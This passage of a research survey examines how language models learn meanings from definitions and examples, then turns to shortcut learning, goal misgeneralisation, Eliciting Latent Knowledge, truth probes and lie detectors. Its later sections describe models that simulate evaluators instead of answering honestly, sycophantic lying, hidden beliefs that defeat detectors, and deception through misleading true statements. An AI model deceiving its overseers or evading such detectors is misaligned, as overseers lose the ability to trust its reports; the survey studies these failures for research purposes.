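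Wojciech Kryszak's objection is harder to dismiss. Engineers also tune the simple controllers that keep machines at a set speed or temperature, and keep the settings that work. If selection for success is enough for a system to represent the world, these controllers seem to represent it too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept this, since a theory of reference need not limit reference to sophisticated systems. But then showing that a chatbot's internal states refer would not show that the chatbot has learned what a word means in any sense that a thermostat hasn't.

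The blog post also discusses newer robot models that train on images, language and movements together. Some internal states in these models persist because they help the robot act successfully, so a state that guides the robot towards cups is connected to cups more directly than any rater could make it. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a system's internal states might represent features of the world that don't match any human concept. If so, the word "hot" in a model's output could refer to hot things because of the word's history in English, even though the state that produced it represented something else.

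## What happens when models are taught by examples and tested on definitions, or the reverse?

Language models are trained to predict the text of definitions just as they are trained to predict any other text. To test whether models can also use them as definitions, researchers have taught models something in one way and questioned them about it in another.

Suppose a model trains on "A vixen is a female fox". If it treats the sentence as a definition, it should be able to complete "The word for a female fox is" and pick out the vixens from descriptions of several animals. A second model might train only on descriptions of animals, each labelled "vixen" or "not vixen". It may label new descriptions correctly and still be unable to define "vixen".

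Large models have already trained on many sentences about familiar things, such as foxes, so familiar words are a poor test of what a model learns from one sentence. Most of these experiments therefore use invented names and teach them by fine-tuning an existing model on a small set of texts. The models came out between 2020 and early 2025, so their scores are not a guide to how current systems perform.

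### From examples to a stated rule

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, taught OpenAI's GPT-3.5 nineteen simple functions by example. Each function had a random six-letter name, and none of the 96,000 training texts stated what any function did. About half of the texts were short Python programs that applied one function to a whole number between −99 and 98, with roughly 13 programs for each function and input. The model learned to predict the output. For example, if "kwoats" divides a number by 4 and rounds down, the correct output for −75 is −19. The other texts used eight of the functions in longer calculations.

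The researchers then asked the model to define each function in one line of Python, with no examples in the prompt, and ran the code to check the definition. The model could define most of the simple functions, but its success rate varied oddly. It was right about 65% of the time for the function that subtracts 1 and essentially never for the one that adds 5, which it often said added 1, 2 or 3. Yet in a second experiment with larger numbers, it could define a function that adds 883.

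A model might sometimes answer "adds 14" regardless of its training, so the researchers also counted how often it gave each definition when asked about a different function. A model that picked one of the nineteen definitions at random would be right about 5% of the time.

GPT-3.5 could also work backwards. Given an output of −76 from the function that subtracts 1, it could identify the input as −75, although it had been trained only to predict outputs. So a model trained on labelled examples can learn to make inferences that none of the examples contained.

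This ability probably depended on earlier training as well as the examples. GPT-3.5 had trained on a great deal of text about arithmetic, and Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it was able to invert these functions because it could already invert functions in general. Fine-tuning then only had to connect a new name to an operation the model could already describe and undo. Similarly, Wittgenstein's hearer can learn "sepia" from a sample because they already know what a colour word is. The GPT-3.5 result doesn't show that a system without any prior language could get from examples to a definition.

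The model was less successful at using the new names in combination. For functions it had met only one at a time, its accuracy was 6% above the baseline when it applied one function to the output of another, and 20% above when it added or subtracted two outputs. It reached these levels only after practising such combinations with the other eight functions.

In another task the functions had no names. Each model trained on the outputs of two functions chosen from a list of five, and then had to pick those two from the list. The models did better than the baseline but poorly overall. A name made of random letters contains no information about a function, but it may give the model something to attach the rule to.

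### Reading a statement backwards

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements instead of examples. The statements described invented celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings. A third group of facts appeared in both orders, in separate texts, to give the model a chance to learn that such statements are reversible.

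These sentences identify people and don't define words, but they allow the same pair of inferences. If Barrington is the director, then the director is Barrington. The largest version of GPT-3 gave these percentages of correct answers to newly worded questions:

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
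| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50.0% is partly due to the scoring, because it is harder to match a long description exactly than a name.)

A model could score zero even if training had made the right name more probable, as long as another name was still more probable. So Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the right name with that of a random name from the data. They found no statistically significant difference in twelve training runs across four sizes of GPT-3. Neither other training settings nor a dataset of 40,000 texts helped, and Meta's Llama-1 models failed in the same way.

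Training on instructions gave a similar result. Llama-1 models gave the required answer more than 80% of the time when the instructions had the form "Answer this question with that answer", but less than 7% of the time when the instructions named the answer before the question.

GPT-3 models of all sizes could reverse a statement given in the prompt, scoring 96.67% to 100%. This control is weaker than it seems because, apart from three worked demonstrations, the prompt contained only the statement and the question. A model could therefore get the answer by copying the part of the statement that the question left out.

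Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, ran a harder version with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They put the whole set of celebrity statements in the prompt and compared the probabilities the model gave to four names. It chose the correct name nearly every time. After fine-tuning on the same statements, it scored close to zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come at the end of training texts, whatever the description. The low score therefore partly reflects this strong preference, not just missing knowledge.

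Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is how gradient descent works. Training on "A is B" rewards the model for predicting B from A, so the model may store information about B with A. Nothing in that text requires predicting A from B, so the model isn't rewarded for storing information about A with B.

Other work supports the idea that the training method matters. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen parts such as names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversals. The remedy is practical, but it works by training the model to predict the reverse order too.

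Ordinary text often states a fact in both orders, which can hide the problem. Golovneva and colleagues argue that it persists even with trillions of words of training text, because so many facts are rare. Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-4 for it with questions about celebrities and their parents. GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiments, because nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had trained on and the second set of questions covered only parents GPT-4 had already named correctly.

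A fine-tuned model that fails to make the reverse inference may not be rejecting it, because a reasoner has to retrieve a statement before using it as a premise. People also find it harder to recall a sequence backwards, and someone who can't remember who directed a film may agree at once when reminded. But in Berglund and colleagues' experiments, learning a fact in one order didn't detectably help the models recall it in the other, so what the models had stored didn't work as a two-way definition. The researchers know of no human case as extreme.

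### A statement in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues also tested inferences that need two statements. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" together imply that all troff are yomp. After fine-tuning on 69 such pairs, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right conclusion from six candidates more often than chance. It did much better when the statements were in the prompt. They suggest that word associations may explain some of the success after fine-tuning. A model can use association to infer "All X include Z" from "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z", but the same method gives an invalid conclusion if "some" replaces "all".

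Their largest dataset was closer to how people meet words in ordinary text. It described 110 real categories of animals and objects, with nonsense terms replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives, so "Gruds are a type of abmes" stood for "dogs are a type of mammal". The facts were spread over 2,200 short documents, many resembling encyclopedia articles. Here fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals, so the reversal curse was not absolute. If the texts include the statements that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, a model may produce "eagles are a type of bird" because it associates wings with birds. This would be an association rather than a deduction, but the model's answers could look as if it had treated the first statement as reversible.

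For some categories, the training texts gave only the broader category they belonged to. This is the closest the dataset came to teaching a word by definition, though the definition was only partial. A learner told only that gruds are abmes can infer that gruds are warm-blooded if it has learned that abmes are. After fine-tuning, Gemini did very poorly on questions that required this kind of inference, and having the texts in the prompt hardly helped. So although putting a statement in the prompt usually worked better than fine-tuning, it doesn't guarantee that a model will infer what follows from it.

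The researchers also improved fine-tuning by having a language model read the training texts in its prompt and write out rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data often worked better than putting the original texts in the prompt. Sellars might have accepted this as a way to learn moves within a language, since he thought that people learn them by drill too. But the added texts could include the conclusions the model was tested on. To show that the drill had taught the model to treat definitions as permission to infer, the researchers would need to fine-tune it on a new definition without writing out any consequences, and then ask it for some.

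Treutlein and colleagues got the opposite result: GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 examples in its prompt than after fine-tuning on thousands. The findings don't really conflict, because the experiments used different models and tasks. GPT-3.5 had to work out a hidden function from many cases without writing out any reasoning, whereas a model given a statement in its prompt can apply it directly. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 with examples in the prompt.

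### Definitions from reliable and unreliable sources

People trust a definition from a dictionary more than one from a prankster, even when both have the form "A is B". In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to make this distinction from its training texts.

The researchers gave famous people random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. Each definition consisted of a tag, which was one of two random strings, an alias and a name. Separate texts contained questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did for a living. When a definition had the first tag, the answers were always true of the person it named, so xyz was a queen. When it had the second tag, the answers were always false of that person. For example, if the second tag came with "abc Socrates",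 the answers about abc were false of Socrates.

The researchers fine-tuned Pythia, an openly available model with 2.8 billion parameters, on these definitions and questions. They then trained it on definitions of new aliases, without questions. A third of these definitions had the reliable tag, a third had the unreliable one, and a third had a tag that was new to the model. When later asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag rather than the unreliable one. The difference was small, but it held across 20 runs, each with new aliases and tags. In a variant where neither tag predicted whether a definition fitted the answers, the model's performance did not differ between the two tags.

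This is the best evidence here that a model can do more with a definition than learn to predict its words. In the second stage, the model learned to predict the definitions equally well whichever tag they had, and nothing in that stage rewarded it for using one kind more than the other. Yet it used the definitions with the reliable tag more when answering questions about where someone lived or what they did, which the definitions never mentioned.

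The effect had limits that resemble the reversal curse. When the definitions put the person's name before the alias, the model did very poorly at identifying the person behind an alias, and the difference between the tags disappeared. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with the unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable one, and they could not explain why.

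The researchers consider whether the model had learned to read the tags as something like "this statement is true" and "this statement is false". They find the idea insightful but don't think it explains the results, since it would not have let them predict the effect in advance. There is also a philosophical reason for caution, because the aliases were invented and nothing outside the experiment made it true that xyz was Cleopatra. The reliable tag could only indicate that a definition would agree with other texts. That is useful information about a source, but it doesn't establish that the source is right about the world.

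### Defining a word without applying it

A model may also define a word correctly and then misapply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe a case where GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't rhyme. They call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

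Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get haikus wrong in a predictable way, and asking for a definition will expose the mistake. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every relevant text as valid or invalid, and call the correct one f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on S but differs somewhere else.

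A keystone for people might not work for a model, as the toy world of red and blue objects shows. If people only ever took the label to mean "red" or "round", asking whether it applies to a large red cube would show which they meant. But if a learner could have any of the 16 concepts, its answer would still leave 8 possibilities.

To measure the problem, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "haiku", "Pareto optimality" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. For the concepts that a model had defined correctly, the researchers then asked it to classify examples, generate new ones within given constraints, and edit texts so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The models gave these percentages of wrong answers:

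| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude-3.5 | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Gemini-2.0 | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The published "potemkin rate" for classifying is 0.55, twice the overall figure in the table. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that figure because a model could get half of these yes-or-no questions right by guessing, so a rate of 1 means no better than chance. This convention is reasonable, but a reader could easily take 0.55 to mean that the models misclassified most examples, when they classified nearly three-quarters correctly.

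A more serious problem is that the researchers did not measure how often people make the same mistakes. They give examples of errors they think nobody who understood the concept would make, and some are persuasive. But their framework assumes that a person who passes the keystone interprets the concept correctly everywhere, and people who can define a slant rhyme surely misjudge some pairs of words. Without human scores, we can't tell how much of the 27.5% is peculiar to models.

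Some of the tasks also required more than understanding the concept. In game theory, a model might have to invent a table of payoffs for two players with three options each, in which every number is different and exactly four outcomes are Pareto optimal. (An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.) Gemini-2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every generating task in game theory, but a person who understood the definition might also fail some of them without scrap paper. Arithmetic slips similarly affected the rule-following tests by Barman, Naim and Asher. Claude-3.5, by contrast, made no mistakes when generating examples of psychological biases. When models had to classify Reddit posts by those biases, the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so a model could be marked wrong for agreeing with the one who dissented.

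To test whether a single definition was too easy a keystone, Mancoridis and colleagues added some correctly classified examples to it, then checked whether a model that passed would also get ten more questions right. The longer keystones helped only modestly. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since a model with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right would reach it only about 35% of the time.

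Another of their tests avoids disputes about the right answer. The researchers asked a model to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it whether what it had written was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and Claude-3.5 about 30%. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which both work through a problem at length before answering, did so only about 2% of the time. A consistent model can still be wrong, though, and DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 23.5% of the examples in the main test.

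In a final test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and then marked both those answers and versions with deliberate errors. Their marks were wrong by the test's standard about 31% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this rate as a lower bound on misunderstanding, because if a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection must be wrong. But the mistake needn't be about the concept. In one case, Claude correctly said that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers were third cousins, then rejected that answer. It may have lost count of the generations.

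The evidence shows that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models would apply a word correctly. They may still have got something from the definition, since a model, like Marconi's zoologist, might infer a good deal from a word that it applies badly. But definitions of "haiku" are common in text, so a model can also learn to recite one without using it.

### What the new names are true of

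Another task in *Connecting the Dots* bears more directly on what makes a label true of something. The researchers chose five cities, including Paris, and gave them names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only on the distances and directions between these places and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. When they asked which city a number stood for, the model was right 56% of the time. It could also often pick out a food eaten there from foods of neighbouring countries, although the fine-tuning texts never mentioned food.

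Distances from known places can determine a location, since two usually leave two possibilities and a third usually decides between them. So in a reasonable sense, the training data made "City 50337" a name for Paris and made "City 50337 is in Germany" false. But it did this only because "Sydney" and the other known names already referred to cities. If someone reinterpreted all the place names and the word for distance together, as Putnam did with his planets, "City 50337" would refer to something different too.

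The functions raise Kripke's problem again. A function that subtracts 1 from numbers up to 98 and gives 5 for anything larger would fit the training examples as well as one that always subtracts 1. Treutlein and colleagues tested the models on inputs as far out as 199, but a sceptic can propose a function that changes at 200 instead. When a model writes the definition "n − 1", however, Python's rules determine what that definition gives for a million. If the same model then outputs 5 for a million, its definition and its output can't both be right. An ordinary classifier can't be checked this way, because it can't state a rule to compare with its outputs.

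The check doesn't show whether the model's answer or its definition is wrong. A model that correctly gives 12 for an input of 7 might still define the function as adding 2. We know the definition is wrong only because the researchers wrote the function to add 5.

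## How do labels and intended concepts come apart outside the training distribution?

Unlike the researchers who wrote GPT-3.5's functions, engineers who train a classifier on labelled pictures rarely have a formula for the concept they intend. They have to find inputs that would be classified differently under that concept than under other concepts that fit the training labels, and often such inputs appear only once the classifier is in use.

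*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a medical example. In one collection of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin tube in their chest to treat it. A classifier trained on these X-rays can learn to respond to the tube. It will then score well on held-out X-rays from the same collection, but do worse on untreated patients, the ones it was meant to find.

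The lung and the tube both help to predict the label, and gradient descent strengthens the network's response to whichever lowers the loss fastest. Once the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 by using the tube, its loss on that picture is only about 0.01, so learning about lungs could lower it only slightly.

Lee and colleagues also report a test in which each picture combines a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle. In training, a zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either the digit or the vehicle is enough to predict every label. The test pictures mix digits and vehicles freely, and the correct label is the vehicle. Classifiers trained in the ordinary way were at most 50% accurate, which is what a classifier would score if it used only the digit.

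### Shortcuts in classifiers and agents

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of deep learning stem from one problem, shortcut learning. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) recounts that image classifiers could give the same object different labels in different surroundings, and that some networks relied on a picture's background or texture. The cow classifier that responded only to grass is a hypothetical example of shortcut learning.

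Agents that learn by trial and error from rewards can take shortcuts too. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies to reach a coin, which earns a reward. In every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, so going for the coin and going to the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents often missed it and went to the end of the level.

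In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent typically ignored a coin in the middle of a level. The agent could still get past the obstacles, so it had kept the skills it learned in training. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation to distinguish it from ordinary incompetence.

### What a label of "true" fits

Anyone watching CoinRun can see whether the agent went for the coin. But when a system learns from examples labelled "true", the people who supply the labels may not be able to tell which concept it has learned.

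Suppose labellers mark statements "true" or "false", and a model learns to predict their marks. "Paris is in France" is true, the labellers believe it, and people commonly say it, so the label "true" fits at least three concepts. A popular falsehood, such as the claim that camels store water in their humps, can rule out "commonly said" if the labellers know it is false. But no honest label can rule out "what the labellers believe", because honest labellers mark as true exactly what they believe. That concept and truth give different answers only when the labellers are mistaken, and then the labels match what the labellers believe.

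When some labels are mistaken, training favours a model that predicts what the labellers believe over one that predicts what is true. Suppose the labellers are wrong about 2% of statements, and two models each give one answer a probability of 0.99. The first model always gives that probability to the answer the labellers believe, and its average loss is about 0.01. The second always gives it to the true answer, and its average loss is about 0.10, because its loss on each mistaken label is 4.61.

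### Eliciting latent knowledge

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examined this problem for a system that knows more than its labellers. They imagined an AI system that runs a vault with a diamond in it. A trained predictor predicts what the vault's camera will show after a proposed plan is carried out. People watch the predicted video and reject the plan if the diamond is missing at the end. But if a thief replaces the diamond with a convincing fake during the plan, the video will look fine. To predict that video reliably, the predictor must in some sense have inferred what happens to the diamond.

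"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers adding a "reporter", an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People would train the reporter on plans simple enough for them to be sure of the answers, and hope that it would also answer honestly about plans where they couldn't be sure.

Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. One is the direct translator, which converts the predictor's internal representation of events into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, for example, the translator checks whether a diamond is at any point inside the room. The other is the human simulator, which takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude. They give the same answer to every question that people can answer correctly, so their training losses are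 identical. They disagree in the case of the fake diamond, where the human simulator answers that the diamond is in the room.

Christiano and colleagues count a model as understanding a question if it can predict people's answers to almost any hypothetical question about the terms used. A model that contains a human simulator could easily do this. So by their standard, a system can understand "Is the diamond in the room?" and still have learned to answer "Would people think the diamond is in the room?" instead.

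*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers ways to favour the direct translator that don't depend on the reporter's answers. One is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the more the predictor's way of representing the world differs from ours, the more complicated the translator has to be, and it could eventually become more complicated than the simulator. The paper finds it more promising to penalise reporters that use a lot of computation, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but it still describes cases in which this would fail.

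The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes further penalties and rewards that outside researchers proposed in a competition. One proposal was to reward answers that are hard to predict or that change with the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that fit the video.

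These counterexamples don't show that real training would produce a human simulator, and Christiano and colleagues were unsure which reporter gradient descent would find. They rejected a method as soon as they could describe any plausible case in which it would fail, because they wanted one that would work however capable AI systems became.

### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer under the system's own model of the world. An evaluation simulator instead gives the answer its evaluator would judge most probable.

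In one of their examples, a system learns from an engineer's labels to predict whether computer code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system could have learned to predict either whether code works or what the engineer would say about it. Both predictions match the labels perfectly in training, but they differ on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

They prove two theorems about such cases:

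1. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the system can learn how those mistakes come about, then every system that performs optimally under all conditions is an evaluation simulator, and so is dishonest.
2. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under other conditions, then a training method that is indifferent between systems that perform optimally in training may produce an evaluation simulator.

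The second theorem is more surprising because it applies even when the labels are perfect. But it shows only that such a method *may* go wrong. A learner's biases might still favour one candidate, as in the toy world of 16 concepts, and the theorem doesn't show whether a real training method's biases favour honesty.

Friedl and colleagues assumed that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which rules out the case where nothing in the system's model corresponds to a diamond. This assumption makes their negative result stronger, because the problem arises even in this easier setting. The theorem covers only training that depends on a system's behaviour, whereas other researchers have tried to find truth by examining a model's internals.

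### Looking for truth inside a model

As a language model processes a statement, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. Researchers can record the activations from one layer for many true and false statements, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe is given only the activations, not the statement's text. If the probe also works on new topics, the model might contain a general representation of truth that doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

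Most probes themselves learn from labelled statements, so the question of what a label fits arises again. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that needs no labels of "true" or "false". It takes pairs made up of a statement S and its negation, and minimises this loss over many pairs:

loss = (p(S) + p(not S) − 1)² + min(p(S), p(not S))²

Here p is the probability the probe gives to a statement. The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if the probe clearly favours one statement of the pair. The loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.25 if both are 0.5.

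This removes the labellers' verdicts from the training, but concepts other than truth can also give a low loss. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 in every pair leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't distinguish "true" from "false" without further information. It also can't distinguish "true" from "what most people would say" if most people would accept exactly one statement in each pair.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argued that such methods are unlikely to measure a model's beliefs even if it has some. They also tested Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell's earlier method, which uses labels, on a version of Meta's LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters. Probes trained on statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics were right on 81% to 83% of a new set of scientific facts, but on only 37% to 41% of negations of such facts, like "The earth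 doesn't orbit the sun".

Guessing would have given about 50% accuracy, and a probe that ignored "not" would presumably have scored about 18%, since it would repeat its answers to the original statements. So these probes seem to have responded partly to something like whether the words in a statement belong together. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned some feature that correlated with truth in the training data.

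### Newer tests of transfer

In their 2023 paper *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported better transfer with linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked published probe results by comparing each probe with a classifier given only the wording of the statements. In one case, the probes were trained on true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y", which are true exactly when the bigger number comes first. The reverse holds for statements of the form "x is smaller than y". On those, the probe for a 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7% of the time, so it had apparently learned something close to "the bigger number comes first". The probe for a 70-billion-parameter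 model was right 55% of the time.

The researchers trained another pair of probes on both kinds of statement, which breaks this correlation. When they tested these probes on statements about Spanish-English translation, both were right 97% of the time, while the classifier given only the wording was right 49% of the time. A probe can't learn which translations are correct from the wording of number comparisons, so this is good evidence that the models represented something that true statements about numbers and about translations have in common.

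Later studies have tested larger changes. Many use a score called AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that ranks every pair the wrong way round gets 0. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) varied the difficulty of the statements and the layer probed, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of truth and lying in Llama-3.3-70B.

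| Study | Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poulis and colleagues | Facts about where a city is, layers 4–10 | Negations of such facts | About 0 |
| Poulis and colleagues | One-step sums, layer 25 | City facts, their negations and conjunctions | 0.96 |
| Poulis and colleagues | How many of two cities are in a country | How many of five cities are in a country | 0.57 |
| Poulis and colleagues | Two-step sums | Three-step sums | Below 0.65 |
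| Ying and colleagues | Ordinary true and false statements | Sycophantic and "expectation-inverted" lies | About 0.55 |

The score near 0 comes from early layers. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well, so a study of only one layer could have reached either conclusion. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues also questioned Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion about negation. They suspected that transfer depends more on the language model than on the probe. Poulis and colleagues report that Bao and Zhang's study found strong transfer to simple logical changes but weaker transfer to harder question-answering tests.

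Probes generalise better to statements containing words such as "and" and "or" if their training data include negations. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, trained probes on statements with and without "not", then tested them on fourteen new sets, including conjunctions, disjunctions and facts on open topics. The direction for truth carried over to the new sets, although the best layer differed between models.

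Counting was harder. A probe trained on statements about counts among five cities reached 0.82, so the activations carried information about which of those counts were right. The probe trained on counts among two cities may have done worse on the five-city statements because a model can check two cities without counting. Harder statements were also longer, so length may be another reason that probes failed to transfer.

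### Truth, honesty and what the user expects

Ying and colleagues' results depend on how one interprets the label "lie". For sycophantic lying, they asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked them again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted the model's new answer as a lie if it had changed to match the user's.

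For the "expectation-inverted" lies, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They counted true statements as lies, since these went against what the user had asked for. Because the labels are reversed, a probe that responded only to truth should score near 0 on this test, while one that responded to whether the model was meeting the user's expectations should score near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, which suggests that they responded consistently to neither. A probe trained on the reversed labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it had partly learned to pick out falsehoods.

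It is debatable whether someone who tells the truth when asked to pretend has lied. But the researchers had to decide before they could label the data, and a probe trained only on ordinary statements labelled "true" and "false" wouldn't have learned their decision.

Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their kinds of data together did well on every kind. So the poor transfer shows that training on one kind of statement often fails to find a general direction for truth, not that the model lacks one. They recommend training on data as varied as possible, but warn that "coverage is never guaranteed".

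The hardest test for a lie detector is a model that has learned to hide what it believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors, two of them probes. On 31 openly available models with up to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better with more capable models when prompts told the models to lie. Cooney also tested the detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, which he had checked by reading the models' written reasoning. Both probes and a detector that used the probabilities of a model's answers did much worse on these models. A detector that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that showed up in the reasoning. He concluded that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

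Even a perfect detector of falsehoods would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three openly available models and found that some could reliably deceive with misleading statements that weren't false. A developer who wants to detect deception therefore needs labels for deception, and those labels will also have more than one interpretation.

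### Adding examples that break the correlation

The simplest remedy for a shortcut is to add examples on which it gives the wrong answer, such as X-rays of untreated patients. Sometimes a few such examples are enough. When Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to get coins anywhere in the level, including the other 80%. An agent that collected coins only near the end would have done equally well in training, so the network's inductive bias must also have contributed to this result.

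The negated statements about companies helped much less, so engineers can't assume that a network will generalise from added examples as they would. They also have to think of the shortcut before they can add examples that counter it. The added examples could also introduce a new shortcut, for instance if every untreated patient's X-ray came from a different machine.

For the vault, the difficulty is finding people who can label the examples. Christiano and colleagues considered having a person operate the vault, try to fool the others who watch the video, and then record what really happened. These labels would rule out a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would still miss a trick that depends on physics no human knows.

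Even if AI assistants taught the labellers more physics, a reporter could still simulate the best-informed people that this teaching can produce. Christiano and colleagues argue that training a predictor might be a more efficient way to find some facts than getting people to understand them, in which case the predictor would always represent some facts that people didn't understand. If people instead adopted the predictor's own model of the world, that model might contain nothing they could recognise as a diamond.

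### Training several hypotheses and asking which was meant

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, looks for rival concepts automatically. It trains a network with two or more outputs, called heads, each of which must label the training pictures correctly. A second part of the loss makes the heads' answers as statistically independent as possible on unlabelled pictures from the setting where people will use the network.

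If the heads' answers are independent, knowing that one head answered "cow" doesn't help predict the other's answer. One head may then respond to animals and the other to backgrounds. Making the heads disagree as often as possible wouldn't work, because a head could give the opposite answer to another on every new picture and still rely on the same feature.

After training, the method selects the new pictures on which the heads disagree most, a person labels them, and the method keeps the head that gets the most right. With two heads, one labelled picture of a cow in a desert can be enough to choose between them. With 20 heads, it would take at least five yes-or-no labels to single one out in every case, since four labels have only 16 possible combinations.

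Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of waterbirds and landbirds. In training, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land. They measured each classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. A combination of two networks trained in the ordinary way scored 34.8%, and DivDis scored 82.4%. With 4 labelled pictures from the new setting, DivDis also did better than two other methods did with 128. In the test that combined digits and vehicles, DivDis scored over 75%.

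The gains were less consistent on other datasets. On tumour images from a hospital that had supplied no training labels, DivDis scored 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the next best method. On a set of celebrity portraits, it scored 55.0% on the worst group. A rival method scored 81.1% when researchers could use information about the groups to tune its settings, and 40.6% when they couldn't.

DivDis also needs unlabelled pictures in which the features do not occur together, so someone must already have an idea of where the system will be used. It compares only the concepts its heads happen to learn. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a related approach for agents, which continues training on the test levels without rewards.

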